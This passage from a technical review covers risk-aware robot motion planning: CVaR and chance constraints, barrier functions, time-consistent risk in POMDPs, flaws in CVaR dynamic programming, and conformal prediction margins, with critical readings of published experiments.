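Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations on random maps, each with a goal 8 m away and no error in the robot's position. At a tail fraction of 0.95, where CVaR is close to the average, the robot tended to take short paths. At 0.05, it made long detours over safer ground. (The STEP papers give 1 minus the tail fraction.)

They also tested STEP on a wheeled robot that explored two levels of an abandoned Los Angeles subway, about 200 by 100 m. When they reduced the tail fraction, obstacles on the map grew, narrow openings closed and the planner penalized crossing unknown areas more heavily. The team's earlier planner, which ignored uncertainty, had often switched back and forth as noise made obstacles appear and disappear. In a lava tube in California, a four-legged robot using STEP walked 420 m in 24 minutes and reached every goal.

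The 2023 paper adds tests of the newer parts. At an underground storage site in Kentucky, the team forced a robot into a dangerous tilt on a pile of rubble, and it recovered. The competition course in Louisville combined tunnels, urban areas and caves. Dixit and colleagues show results from six difficult sections:

- an office-like area with narrow corridors and small rooms
- a cluttered warehouse made to look as if an earthquake had hit it
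- stairs in a narrow corridor, which wheeled robots had to recognise as a drop
- a tight passage with debris, vertical pipes and ceiling obstacles
- a crawl-sized cave opening with a rising floor and a falling ceiling
- a small limestone cave with loose rock

They report that the robots planned safe paths in all six sections and got past the hazards, and they provide camera images, height maps, risk maps and planned paths as evidence. They don't report how many attempts the robots made or how often the robots fell or got stuck, and they didn't run another planner on the same sections for comparison. The results show that CVaR planning can run on a real robot in very difficult terrain, typically using about one processor core, but not how much of the success came from CVaR rather than from better maps, changes of gait or recovery behaviours.

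The STEP paper lists several limitations. The method does not predict moving obstacles, so a robot cannot plan to avoid falling debris or react to rubble that shifts beneath it. Its terrain analysis is the same at every speed, and it can only roughly distinguish mud from ordinary ground by lidar brightness.

### Obstacles in uncertain positions

The planner needs a limit on the risk of collision with people, vehicles and other obstacles whose position is uncertain. A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision. If errors are normally distributed and the robot's motion is linear, this means keeping a fixed extra distance from obstacles.

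With other distributions, planners often use samples, and a chance constraint then makes the planning problem much harder to solve. With 100 samples and a tail fraction of 0.05, the planner may ignore any five samples, and there are about 75 million ways to choose them. A CVaR limit replaces this choice with an average over the worst samples, which standard optimisation methods handle well. Any plan that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint, but CVaR limits are more conservative, as *CC-VPSTO* (2024) points out. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) still uses CVaR because a chance constraint made its problem too hard to solve.

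Hakobyan, Kim and Yang (2019), in *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control Using CVaR-Constrained Optimization*, also prefer CVaR because it reflects how severe a violation is. If a robot has a 3% chance of ending up 1 m inside a forbidden area, the CVaR of that distance at a tail fraction of 0.05 is 0.6 m. If it has the same chance of ending up 10 m inside, the CVaR is 6 m.

For a cost that is never negative, such as the distance from the safe region, the limit on CVaR must be above zero to avoid worst-case planning. *Learning-based distributionally robust motion control with Gaussian processes* sets a small positive tolerance for the CVaR of this distance. A tolerance of zero would allow no chance of leaving the region.

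Hakobyan and colleagues plan in two stages, like STEP. They first find a reference path with RRT*, which grows a tree of random paths and keeps improving them. A controller then follows this path while limiting the CVaR of entering unsafe areas around moving obstacles. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor. The final optimization problem still includes yes-or-no choices, as is common when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. CVaR does not remove this difficulty, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right may go straight through the obstacle.

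*Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) replaces CVaR with the stricter EVaR and gives each obstacle its own risk limit, so a designer could require more caution around a person than around a parked cart. According to Akella and colleagues, the method also guarantees recursive feasibility, meaning that if the planner finds a valid plan now, it will find another at the next step.

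Distributionally robust planners, such as that of Beklaryan and colleagues, guard against errors in the estimated distribution by limiting the CVaR under every distribution close to the estimate. *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) applies this idea to several robots that share information. The method assumes that the robots communicate without delay, and it must handle other obstacles separately because the planner cannot control them.

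The earlier bollard example shows how much space each type of limit requires. The gap between robot and bollard has a standard deviation of 0.25 m, and the tail fraction is 0.05. The robust version allows for an average shift of 1 cm in the distribution.

| Limit | Smallest allowed gap |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 0.41 m |
| CVaR | 0.52 m |
| EVaR | 0.61 m |
| Distributionally robust CVaR | 0.72 m |
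| Worst case | no gap is large enough |

If the pavement leaves room for a gap of only 0.6 m, the first two limits allow the robot to pass, but the others do not.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. Akella and colleagues describe a version for risk measures. With CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes for h at the next step must be at least a fixed fraction of its current value:

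CVaR(next h) ≥ k × current h, with k between 0 and 1

High values of h are good, so CVaR here averages the lowest values. If k is 0.8 and the robot is 1 m from the edge, the worst outcomes for the next step must average at least 0.8 m from the edge. If the robot is 0.1 m away, they must average at least 0.08 m, so it can only approach the edge slowly. A controller can take the command from any planner and change it just enough to meet this condition, so a barrier function is useful as a last check before the robot moves.

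One application was to Cassie, a two-legged robot that walked between obstacles. The controller used a simplified model of walking and treated the model's errors as random disturbances. In simulation, the robot left the safe area without a barrier function and with one based on the average, but stayed inside with one based on CVaR. The real robot also stayed inside in a laboratory test. However, a motion-capture system tracked its position precisely, so the test covered uncertainty about the robot's movement but not about its perception.

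Newer methods adjust the tail fraction as the robot moves. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) does this at every step, and widens the safety margin when the robot and an obstacle are approaching each other quickly. One of its examples has 20 obstacles that do not avoid the robot. *DiffCVaR* uses reinforcement learning to adjust the risk level, with a separate CVaR limit for each way an obstacle might behave. It aims to limit the probability of any collision during the whole run, which is stricter than a limit at each step.

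### Two planners from 2026

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses CVaR both as a quantity to minimize and as a limit, and applies it to a belief about something the robot cannot observe directly. In the simulated task, a robot arm inserts a box into a partly filled shelf. The box has 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but the initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. If the arm aimed at this estimate, its sideways error would be within this clearance only about 53% of the time.

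The planner represents its belief about the slot with 16 particles and simulates 64 candidate movements against each one, looking 0.6 seconds ahead. In each simulation, it finds the smallest safety margin at any point, based on clearance, contact force and the load on the grip. For each movement, the average of the worst margins must not be negative. The planner then combines the candidates into one movement, giving the best ones the most weight.

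| | Tail fraction 0.5 | Tail fraction 0.1 | Tail fraction 0.05 | Comparison planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful insertions | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
| Trials with outside contact | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More caution improved both safety and success here, because a collision usually ruins the insertion. But with only 11 trials per setting, the gain from 55% to 82% is just three trials and could easily be chance. The comparison planner used only the average of the belief and also left out both CVaR terms, so its lower score of 50% doesn't show which change mattered, and 50% is not a possible result from 11 trials.

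With 16 particles, a tail fraction of 0.05 covers less than one particle. The planner rounds this up to one, so the most cautious setting was worst-case planning over a small sample.

Enwerem and colleagues prove that meeting the limit at one planning step keeps the probability of a violation over the next 0.6 seconds at or below the tail fraction. These bounds add up over many steps, so at a tail fraction of 0.1, the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a violation after nine steps, or 0.45 seconds of movement. They note that the bound is conservative because consecutive plans overlap. They also state that their sampled version does not guarantee the limit and that they tested only one task, without hardware. Each step took 1.2 seconds to compute, they report, but the robot needs a new command every 0.05 seconds.

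Han and Zhu designed RCSP, which weighs several simple guesses about how obstacles will move, for a different problem, in which a movement is safe now but leads the robot into a gap that is about to close. RCSP completed 60 bottleneck runs without a collision. Their version of DWA, a widely used method that picks velocities by looking a short time ahead, collided in all 60 of those runs.

RCSP succeeded in only 80% of runs on DynaBARN, a public benchmark with moving obstacles, compared with 97% for the maintained version of DWA and 93% for TEB, another established planner. RCSP did better than a variant that could not update its guesses (63%), but with 30 runs the difference was not conclusive. RCSP's perfect score in the bottlenecks is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-tuned planner elsewhere.

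In another test, Han and Zhu added only RCSP's final safety filter to a standard navigation system. The success rate rose from 53% to 97% without CVaR. They present RCSP as an addition to existing planners and acknowledge that it is slower, moves less smoothly and has not been tested on a real robot.

### Why a robot freezes

A limit on CVaR can also cause the freezing robot problem, because every path may break the limit. Suppose the delivery robot can pass an oncoming pedestrian with a gap of 0.8 m. The standard deviation of the pedestrian's sideways position grows by 0.15 m for every second the robot looks ahead. At a tail fraction of 0.05, the CVaR limit requires a gap of 2.06 standard deviations. If they meet in two seconds, the robot needs 0.62 m and can go ahead. If they meet in three seconds, it needs 0.93 m and has to wait.

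Waiting solves the problem when there is one pedestrian, because the prediction improves as the person gets closer. It doesn't work in a steady crowd, where someone else is always three seconds away and still hard to predict. Standing still may also exceed the risk limit, since people can walk into a stationary robot. Trautman's cafeteria experiments showed that part of the solution is a better model of how people make room for one another.

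The choice of limit also matters. The pass in three seconds has a 3.8% collision probability, so a chance constraint at 5% would allow it. A CVaR limit at a tail fraction of 0.1, which requires 0.79 m, would also allow it.

Han and Zhu explain that when a planner scores each movement by its worst simulated future, one extreme sample can make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour even if most futures are safe. CVaR avoids this only if the tail contains several samples, so a planner that uses too few samples can still be overcautious.

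Errors in the map can close off paths in the same way. Akella and colleagues note that it is hard to find any path through the corridors in the office-like section of the DARPA course if the map enlarges the obstacles too much.

### When the limit gives way

STEP has three ways to relax its limits. The planner can always exceed some of them slightly, but incurs a penalty for doing so. If it finds no path, it can gradually raise the tail fraction, which moves CVaR closer to the average. If the robot is trapped in an area where the risk is above the maximum, STEP picks a nearby goal outside the area that keeps the dangerous part of the path short, and raises the maximum until the robot can get there.

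The penalty weakens the limit even when a valid path exists, because it is proportional to the square of the violation and so adds almost nothing to the objective for very small violations. Suppose exceeding the limit by v lowers the rest of the objective by 2v and adds a penalty of 100v². The total is then minimized at v = 0.01, not zero. Enwerem and colleagues use a penalty proportional to the violation itself. With their weight of 250, the penalty would be 250v, which is larger than the 2v reduction for any violation.

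Raising the tail fraction and raising the maximum risk can also lead the robot to different places. Suppose the maximum CVaR is 0.5 and the robot is trapped between these two patches of ground:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at tail fraction 0.05 | Tail fraction at which CVaR falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, clearly visible | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Poorly visible ground | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

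If STEP raises the maximum risk, the rough ground becomes available first, at 0.55. If it raises the tail fraction instead, the poorly visible ground becomes available first, because a higher tail fraction gives less weight to uncertainty. A trapped robot would then head for the ground it knows least about, which could contain a drop. Taking another look first would be safer. Fan and colleagues found that CVaR falls as a robot gets closer and its sensors cover the area better, so a second look may reveal a path within the existing limit.

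There is a good case for letting a robot exceed its risk limit in a cave. A trapped robot may already be above the limit, and staying still would end the mission without making the robot safer. Moving often endangers only the robot, while a delay on a rescue mission could harm the person it is looking for.

However, a limit that the planner can always relax is only a strong preference. The guarantee that the collision probability stays below the original tail fraction no longer applies to decisions made after relaxing the limit, which are the most dangerous ones. Suppose a robot relaxes its limit in 1% of its decisions, and each of those carries a 20% chance of an accident, compared with 0.1% for the others. About two thirds of its accidents would then happen after it relaxed the limit, and a test report that covered only normal operation would omit them.

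Relaxing the limit for a delivery robot could put pedestrians at risk just to save time. The robot can usually stop safely, so it should wait or call an operator instead. A car that stops on a motorway or a level crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving, so its designer has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of each path.

A designer can allow some flexibility and still enforce a limit by setting a second, higher maximum that the robot may never exceed. The STEP papers describe letting the robot take increasing risk until it escapes, but do not mention such a maximum. Another option is to limit the total risk of a journey, as *DiffCVaR* aims to do, and let the robot decide where to take that risk. With a total of 5% over 100 decisions, it could accept 4% for one decision in a difficult passage if it kept the other 99 to 0.01% each. But a limit of 0.01% is hard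 to check by sampling, because only about one sample in 10,000 falls in the tail, and the shelf experiment used just 16 particles.

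## Sequences of decisions when the true state is hidden

A robot's movements change what it will see next, so a good plan may include steps that only gather information. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a cost for each action in each state, and two probability models. The motion model gives the chance of each next state after an action, and the sensor model gives the chance of each observation in each state.

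The robot never observes the state directly. After each action a and observation z, it updates its belief b:

new b(x′) ∝ P(z | x′) × Σ P(x′ | x, a) × b(x)

The sum over all old states x predicts where things have moved. The rest, including the final rescaling, is Bayes' rule, as in the dark patch example.

Suppose a robot believes that a pedestrian is waiting with probability 0.8 and crossing with probability 0.2. If one in ten waiting pedestrians starts to cross each second, the robot predicts probabilities of 0.72 for waiting and 0.28 for crossing one second later. The detector then reports "crossing", as it does for 90% of crossing pedestrians and 20% of waiting ones. The new probability of crossing is 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.144) ≈ 0.64.

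A POMDP planner looks ahead by building a tree of actions, possible observations and the resulting beliefs. With five actions and five observations per step, the tree has 15,625 beliefs after three steps, so practical planners explore only the promising branches.

In the simpler Markov decision process (MDP), the robot knows the current state. A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, which is why many results about MDPs carry over.

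### When a risk assessment contradicts itself

A plan that minimises a robot's average total cost remains optimal by that measure as the robot carries it out, but a plan that minimises the CVaR of its total cost may not.

Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with a tree of scenarios. The robot accepts a plan if the CVaR of its final cost, at a tail fraction of 2/3, is at most zero. It would accept the plan in every state it could reach after the first step, but it rejects the plan at the start. In an invented tree with the same property, the first step leads to state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the final cost is 10 with probability 1/3 and −10 (a gain) with probability 2/3. In B, it is always 0.

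- In A, the worst two thirds of outcomes are half losses of 10 and half gains of 10, so the CVaR is 0.
- In B, the CVaR is also 0.
- At the start, the worst two thirds consist of the loss in A, with probability 1/6, and everything in B, with probability 1/2. The CVaR is (10 × 1/6) / (2/3) = 2.5.

When risk is measured at the start, the outcomes in B fill the rest of the tail because they are worse than the gains in A, so those gains no longer offset the loss.

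The contradiction can also go the other way. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example with two successive moves, each up or down. The cost is 100 if the moves differ and 0 if they match. The probability of "up" is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the risk measure takes the higher of the two expected costs. After the first move, the risk is 60 whether that move was up or down. But at the start the risk is 48, because the same probability applies to both moves. At the start, a decision-maker using this measure would therefore prefer the gamble to a certain cost of 50, but after either first move would prefer the certain cost.

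A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever one option is at least as risky as another in every state at the next step, it is also at least as risky now.

Inconsistency can make a robot abandon its plan. Suppose a delivery robot has a 10% chance of finding its route blocked, and incurs no cost if the route is clear. If the route is blocked, it can turn back at a cost of 30, or squeeze past the obstruction, which costs 100 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. When the robot plans at the depot with α = 0.1, the blocked route makes up the whole tail, so the CVaR of each option is its average cost when the route is blocked, which is 20 for squeezing past and 30 for turning back. The robot plans to squeeze past. When it reaches the obstruction and recalculates with the same α, squeezing past has a CVaR of 100, so it turns back.

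Majumdar and Pavone also want a related property, which they call the local property. It requires that a decision not depend on scenarios the robot knows can no longer occur. They warn that a robot whose risk measure lacks these properties may deliberately seek losses, or may judge a task feasible when it is infeasible no matter what happens.

### Committing to a plan or nesting the risk

*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two ways to deal with the inconsistency. One is precommitment, where the robot makes its plan at the start and sticks to it. In the example, it would squeeze past the obstruction and achieve the CVaR of 20 that it calculated at the depot. Precommitment is hard to combine with model predictive control, because each new plan is optimized over a new tail.

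The other way is to use a risk measure that is consistent by construction. A nested risk measure applies a one-step measure ρ repeatedly, starting from the last cost:

Z₀ + ρ( Z₁ + ρ( Z₂ + … + ρ(Z_N) ) )

At each step, the robot treats the risk of everything that follows as a cost. For the tree with states A and B, the nested CVaR at the start is the CVaR of 0 and 0, which is 0, so the robot accepts the plan throughout. For the blocked route, the nested CVaR is 100 for squeezing past and 30 for turning back, so the robot plans from the start to turn back. Both papers by Pavone cite a proof by Ruszczyński that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form.

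If the costs of the steps are independent and the robot's route is fixed, the nested CVaR is the sum of the CVaRs of the steps, because the risk of the later steps is then a constant and, by translation invariance, adds directly to the CVaR of the current step. STEP's search adds up the CVaR of each step along a path, so it uses a nested measure. In the earlier example of two unrelated dark patches, the nested CVaR is 94, while the CVaR of the total cost is 86.8.

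The gap can be much larger when a high cost requires one rare event to follow another. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of sliding into a gutter, and a robot in the gutter has a 10% chance of being hit by a car, at a cost of 100. The overall probability of being hit is 1%. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the total cost is 0.01 × 100 / 0.1 = 10. The nested CVaR is 100, as if the collision were certain. Collisions make up the worst tenth of outcomes for a robot in the gutter, so the CVaR there is 100. Sliding into the gutter makes up the worst tenth of outcomes at the start, so the nested CVaR at the start is also 100.

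The limit on how much the adversary can change the probabilities partly explains the difference. Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that, for the CVaR of the total cost, the adversary's factors along a path can multiply to at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can multiply the chance of the gutter by ten and leave the chance of the car alone, or multiply both by about 3.16. Either way, the probability of being hit rises from 1% to 10%, which gives an expected cost of 10. Under the nested measure, the adversary can use a factor of ten at every step, so it can make both events certain. Chow and colleagues call the nested measure very conservative.

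Nested measures are also hard to interpret. A robot's owner can understand "the average cost of the worst tenth of trips", but the nested figure is an average of the worst tenth of values that are themselves averages of a worst tenth, and so on for every step. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nested measures for sequences of decisions and leave open whether a measure could be both consistent and easy to interpret. This advice would not suit their imaginary certification agency, which needs a statement about the total cost of a trip because that is what a deposit covers. The nested figure of 100 is a poor guide to the total cost of the gutter trip, since 99% of such trips cost nothing.

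### Three places to apply CVaR

When the state is hidden, a designer must also choose which uncertainty the risk measure covers. Pariente and Indelman compare three options. In the equations below, c(x, a) is the cost of action a in state x, and c(b, a) is its average over the belief b. V is the value the planner assigns to a belief, and lower values are better. The equations omit the discount factor, which gives later costs slightly less weight.

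Static CVaR applies to the total cost of the whole sequence:

V(b₀) = CVaR[ c(b₀, a₀) + c(b₁, a₁) + … ]

Iterated CVaR is a nested measure that applies to the value of the next belief, b′:

V(b) = c(b, a) + CVaR over b′ of V(b′)

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, built this option into several existing planners. Later in 2026 they proposed a third option, which applies CVaR to the immediate cost over the states in the current belief and averages over the future:

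V(b) = CVaR over x of c(x, a) + average over b′ of V(b′)

The dark patch example shows what each option covers. Suppose α = 0.1 and the robot has to drive over the patch. In one case, it crosses without observing anything more. In the other, it learns what the patch is just before it crosses, when it is too late to stop.

| | Robot crosses without learning more | Robot learns what the patch is, then crosses |
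|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | 4.7 | 47 |
| Iterated CVaR | 4.7 | 47 |
| Immediate-cost CVaR | 47 | 4.7 |

In both cases the robot has a 2% chance of falling and no choice to make, so the danger is the same. Static and iterated CVaR give the low figure in the first case because their equations average the cost over the belief before applying CVaR. Immediate-cost CVaR gives the low figure in the second case because it averages over what the robot might learn.

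Static CVaR has this weakness because this comparison defines it using costs averaged over the belief. If the designer applies CVaR to the costs of the actual states, c(x, a), the result is 47 in both cases. A planner can estimate this value by simulating complete runs, each with its own hidden state. This version covers uncertainty about both the current state and the future, but it is still time-inconsistent and hard to optimise.

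Immediate-cost CVaR is much easier to use because a standard planner only has to change how it calculates cost. Its main limitation, which Pariente and Indelman acknowledge, is that it does not directly control the worst total costs and may underestimate them when costs at different steps are strongly related. A later section discusses errors that persist over time.

### How errors grow with the horizon

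The three options also differ in how sampling error grows as the planner looks further ahead. For static CVaR with a fixed plan, the planner can simulate complete runs and use the estimators described earlier. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the range of possible total costs does, and it contains the factor 1/α once.

With iterated CVaR, the planner estimates a tail from other estimates of tails, and each level can multiply the error by 1/α. For a horizon of T steps, Pariente and Indelman's upper limit contains this factor:

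T + (T − 1)/α + (T − 2)/α² + … + 1/α^(T−1)

For five steps at α = 0.1, the sum is 5 + 40 + 300 + 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,345. At α = 1, where CVaR is the average, the sum is 15.

With immediate-cost CVaR, the corresponding factor is 15 at every α. The planner calculates the CVaR directly from the particles in each belief, so sampling future beliefs adds only the ordinary error of an average, which grows with the square of the horizon. The difference between the particles and the true belief adds a second error, which contains a single factor of 1/α. These are all guaranteed upper limits, and real errors can be far smaller.

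### Experiments in four simulated tasks

Pariente and Indelman tested immediate-cost CVaR with two established POMDP planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW. They compared it with the ordinary version of each planner, which uses average costs, and with the iterated version. Each combination of planner and task ran for 500 episodes at α = 0.1.

In the navigation task, called LightDark, obstacles carried a penalty of 400 with probability 0.1. In the pushing task, the robot had to push an object past an obstacle that carried a penalty of 50 with probability 0.1. In laser tag, it pursued a target through an area with two danger zones. In a version of Pac-Man, it had to avoid two ghosts, and a collision with one carried a penalty of 100 with probability 0.2. The table shows the average number of dangerous encounters per episode.

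| Task | Planner | Ordinary | Iterated | Immediate-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Navigation | POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing | PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
| Pushing | POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Laser tag | PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| Laser tag | POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man | PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

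The new method had fewer dangerous encounters than the ordinary planner in every row. The largest reduction was in laser tag, where steps in a danger zone fell from 4.03 to 0.04 with POMCPOW. Iterated CVaR did just as well, with 0.02.

The laser tag result depends heavily on how Pariente and Indelman designed the danger zones. Each zone gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 with probability 0.1, which average to zero, so an ordinary planner gained nothing by avoiding them. At α = 0.1, the penalties make up exactly the worst 10% of outcomes, and the CVaR is 90. The experiment shows that the new planner responds to a risk that doesn't show up in the average. But this risk came from a random penalty as well as from uncertainty about the robot's state, so the test doesn't isolate the problem the method was designed to solve.

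In the pushing task, the new method was safer but reached the goal in only 27% of episodes with PFT-DPW and 33% with POMCPOW, compared with 59 to 71% for the other planners. The object had to pass close to the obstacle, so the planner often took a detour or gave up. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α and suggest that a higher value would balance safety and reaching the goal differently.

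That explanation is incomplete, because iterated CVaR with POMCPOW used the same α and reached the goal in 71% of episodes, with fewer collisions than the ordinary planner. The iterated version had about 3.1 collisions per goal reached, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary planner and 5.0 for the new method. An operator who has to repeat the task until the object arrives might see more collisions with the new method, even though it looks safest per episode.

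The paper's main score favours the new method because it is the sum of the immediate-cost CVaRs, which the new method minimises. Pariente and Indelman also tuned every planner to do well on this score. The score is also calculated from each planner's own belief, which may leave out a hazard. The counts of dangerous encounters are a fairer comparison, since no planner minimised them directly.

Pariente and Indelman also report the CVaR of the total cost over the 500 episodes. Their figures support their claim that their method had the best results in all four tasks when used with PFT-DPW, but not with POMCPOW. There, the iterated version had a lower CVaR in navigation (76.6 against 86.2) and Pac-Man (41.6 against 45.5), and was nearly equal in laser tag (11.4 against 11.5). They give no confidence intervals for these figures. The new method also had a higher average cost than the ordinary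 planner in Pac-Man, 14.5 against 9.6 with POMCPOW.

The experiments hardly test the claimed advantage over long horizons. After tuning, the iterated planners looked only two to five steps ahead and the new ones two to six, which is too short for compounding errors to matter much.

### An algorithm that missed the best plan

Dynamic programming is the usual way to find the best sequence of decisions. It starts at the last step, finds the best action in every state, and works backwards using the values it has already found. To do this for static CVaR, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* added the current tail fraction to the state. Its method relies on a correct formula for splitting the CVaR of a fixed plan among the possible next states:

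CVaR at α = max over q of Σ q(s) × CVaR at α q(s)/p(s) of the cost from state s

Here p(s) is the true probability of state s, and q(s) is the probability an adversary assigns to s, which can be at most p(s)/α. The algorithm applies this formula while choosing the best action in each state. Chow and colleagues claimed that the algorithm finds the best plan for every tail fraction in a single calculation, and many later methods built on it.

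*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the algorithm can miss the best plan, however finely it divides the range of tail fractions. The paper's counterexample, converted here from rewards to costs, has two equally likely states and α = 0.5. In state 1, the robot chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In state 2, the cost is always 90.

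The average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 114 if the robot commits to the gamble and 100 if it commits to the certain cost, so 100 is the best it can achieve. But the algorithm returns 96. The next table shows how the expected cost that the formula assigns to each choice varies with the probability the adversary gives to state 1.

| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Gamble | Certain cost |
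|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 |

The robot actually commits to one column before the adversary picks the worst row, which gives 114 for the gamble and 100 for the certain cost. The algorithm reverses this order. The adversary picks a row first and the robot responds with the better action, so the adversary can get no more than 96. The two actions are tied in that row, so the algorithm may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is 114.

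Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that when the value the algorithm calculates for a plan differs from the plan's true CVaR, the calculated value understates the risk. They also found an MDP in which no single plan that adjusts its actions to the current tail fraction is best for every starting α. They recommend training separate plans for the risk levels that matter.

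The link between CVaR and robustness still holds, because it concerns the CVaR of a given plan and not the search for the best one. Other methods avoid the error by tracking the cost so far and using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which includes a set-aside amount c. Once c is fixed, the planner only has to minimise the average excess over c, which ordinary dynamic programming can do if the state includes how much of c remains. The planner then repeats the calculation for different values of c. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result doesn't affect these methods, but the calculation is slow because the running cost can take any value.

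VaR doesn't have this problem either, and Hau and colleagues give a correct dynamic program for it. A published decomposition for EVaR has a worse problem, because it can give the wrong value even for a fixed plan.

### When to look again

A robot that is unsure about the dark patch can also take another look before it decides. Suppose the delivery robot can view the patch from a different angle at a cost of 1. The new view looks clear for 95% of shadows, 10% of debris patches and 1% of drops, and otherwise gives a warning. The robot drives on if the view is clear and takes the detour if it gets a warning.

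The view is clear with probability 0.872. The chance of a drop then falls from 2% to 0.02% and the chance of debris from 7% to 0.8%, so the CVaR of driving on at α = 0.1 falls from 47 to 1.3. With immediate-cost CVaR, the value of looking again is:

1 + 0.872 × 1.3 + 0.128 × 5 = 2.7

This is better than the detour, which costs 5. Other ways of applying CVaR lead to different decisions. In each row below, the robot chooses the option with the lowest value.

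| | Drive on | Detour | Look, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 4.7 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Immediate-cost CVaR | 47 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Static CVaR of the actual cost | 47 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Iterated CVaR | 4.7 | 5 | 6 |

With static CVaR, the robot takes the detour straight away. If it looked first, it would get a warning 12.8% of the time, so most of the worst tenth of trips would include both the look and the detour. At α = 0.5, ordinary trips without a warning make up much of the tail, and the CVaR of looking falls to 2.5, so the robot looks.

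Iterated CVaR gives the worst decision of the four. It averages the present danger of driving on but evaluates a second look as if the result will be bad, so the robot drives over the patch without looking again. A designer who uses iterated CVaR with hidden states therefore has to check that it doesn't penalize gathering information.

Another look is worth its cost only if some result would change what the robot does. Suppose there is no detour, and the only alternative to driving on is to call an operator at a cost of 40. A robot that minimises average cost would drive on even after a warning, because driving on then has an average cost of 36, so it gains nothing from looking. With immediate-cost CVaR, the robot would call the operator if it couldn't look, at a cost of 40. Looking first reduces this to 7.2, because the robot usually finds that it can drive on. Caution thus makes information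 more valuable when the safe alternative has a high cost. It makes information less valuable when the low-cost detour is available, where the robot that minimises average cost would accept a cost of up to 3.9 for the look, and the cautious robot only up to 3.3.

Pariente and Indelman prove that an observation never raises the CVaR of a given cost on average, which supports having the robot look first. If the robot looked at the patch and then drove on regardless of what it saw, the average CVaR of driving on would fall from 47 to 27, even though the robot would be just as likely to fall into a hole. A designer should therefore count only the benefit that comes from better decisions.

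The example also assumes that errors in the new view are independent of errors in the first. If the robot looks again from the same place with the same camera, it may repeat its first mistake, and treating the repetition as new evidence would make it overconfident. A different angle, a shorter distance or a different sensor is more likely to help. The robot must also be able to wait safely while it looks.

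## Bounding perception errors with held-out data

Every calculation so far depends on the robot's probabilities, which may be wrong. Conformal prediction bounds perception errors without relying on them. The designer measures the errors on scenes not used in training and uses the measurements to set a safety margin with a guaranteed coverage rate. This works with any detector and any distribution of errors, but it requires the strong assumption that new scenes come from the same distribution as the measured ones.

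### From detector errors to a safety margin

Suppose the delivery robot's detector draws a box around each obstacle. The designer wants to enlarge the boxes so that they contain every obstacle in at least 95% of new scenes, which means an allowed miss rate α of 0.05. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n held-out scenes and measure where the obstacles really are.
2. For each scene, find the smallest margin that would make the detector's boxes contain all the obstacles. This is the scene's score.
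3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. From then on, add that margin to every box the detector draws.

With 99 scenes, k is 95. If the five largest scores are 0.31, 0.34, 0.40, 0.55 and 2.40 m, the robot adds 0.31 m to each side of every box.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With probability 95% it lands in the first 95 places, where the margin is large enough. This assumes the scenes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scenes is equally likely. Independent scenes from one source meet this assumption. It fails if, for example, the 99 old scenes are from summer and the new one is from winter.

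If k is larger than n, no finite margin is enough. Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, give the minimum number of samples as (1 − α)/α, which is 19 scenes for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error in the set.

Their own controller applies the formula to samples from the robot's belief about its physical properties, such as the length of a hanging load. They acknowledge that the guarantee then holds only if this belief is correct. Using held-out scenes with measured obstacles avoids this weakness.

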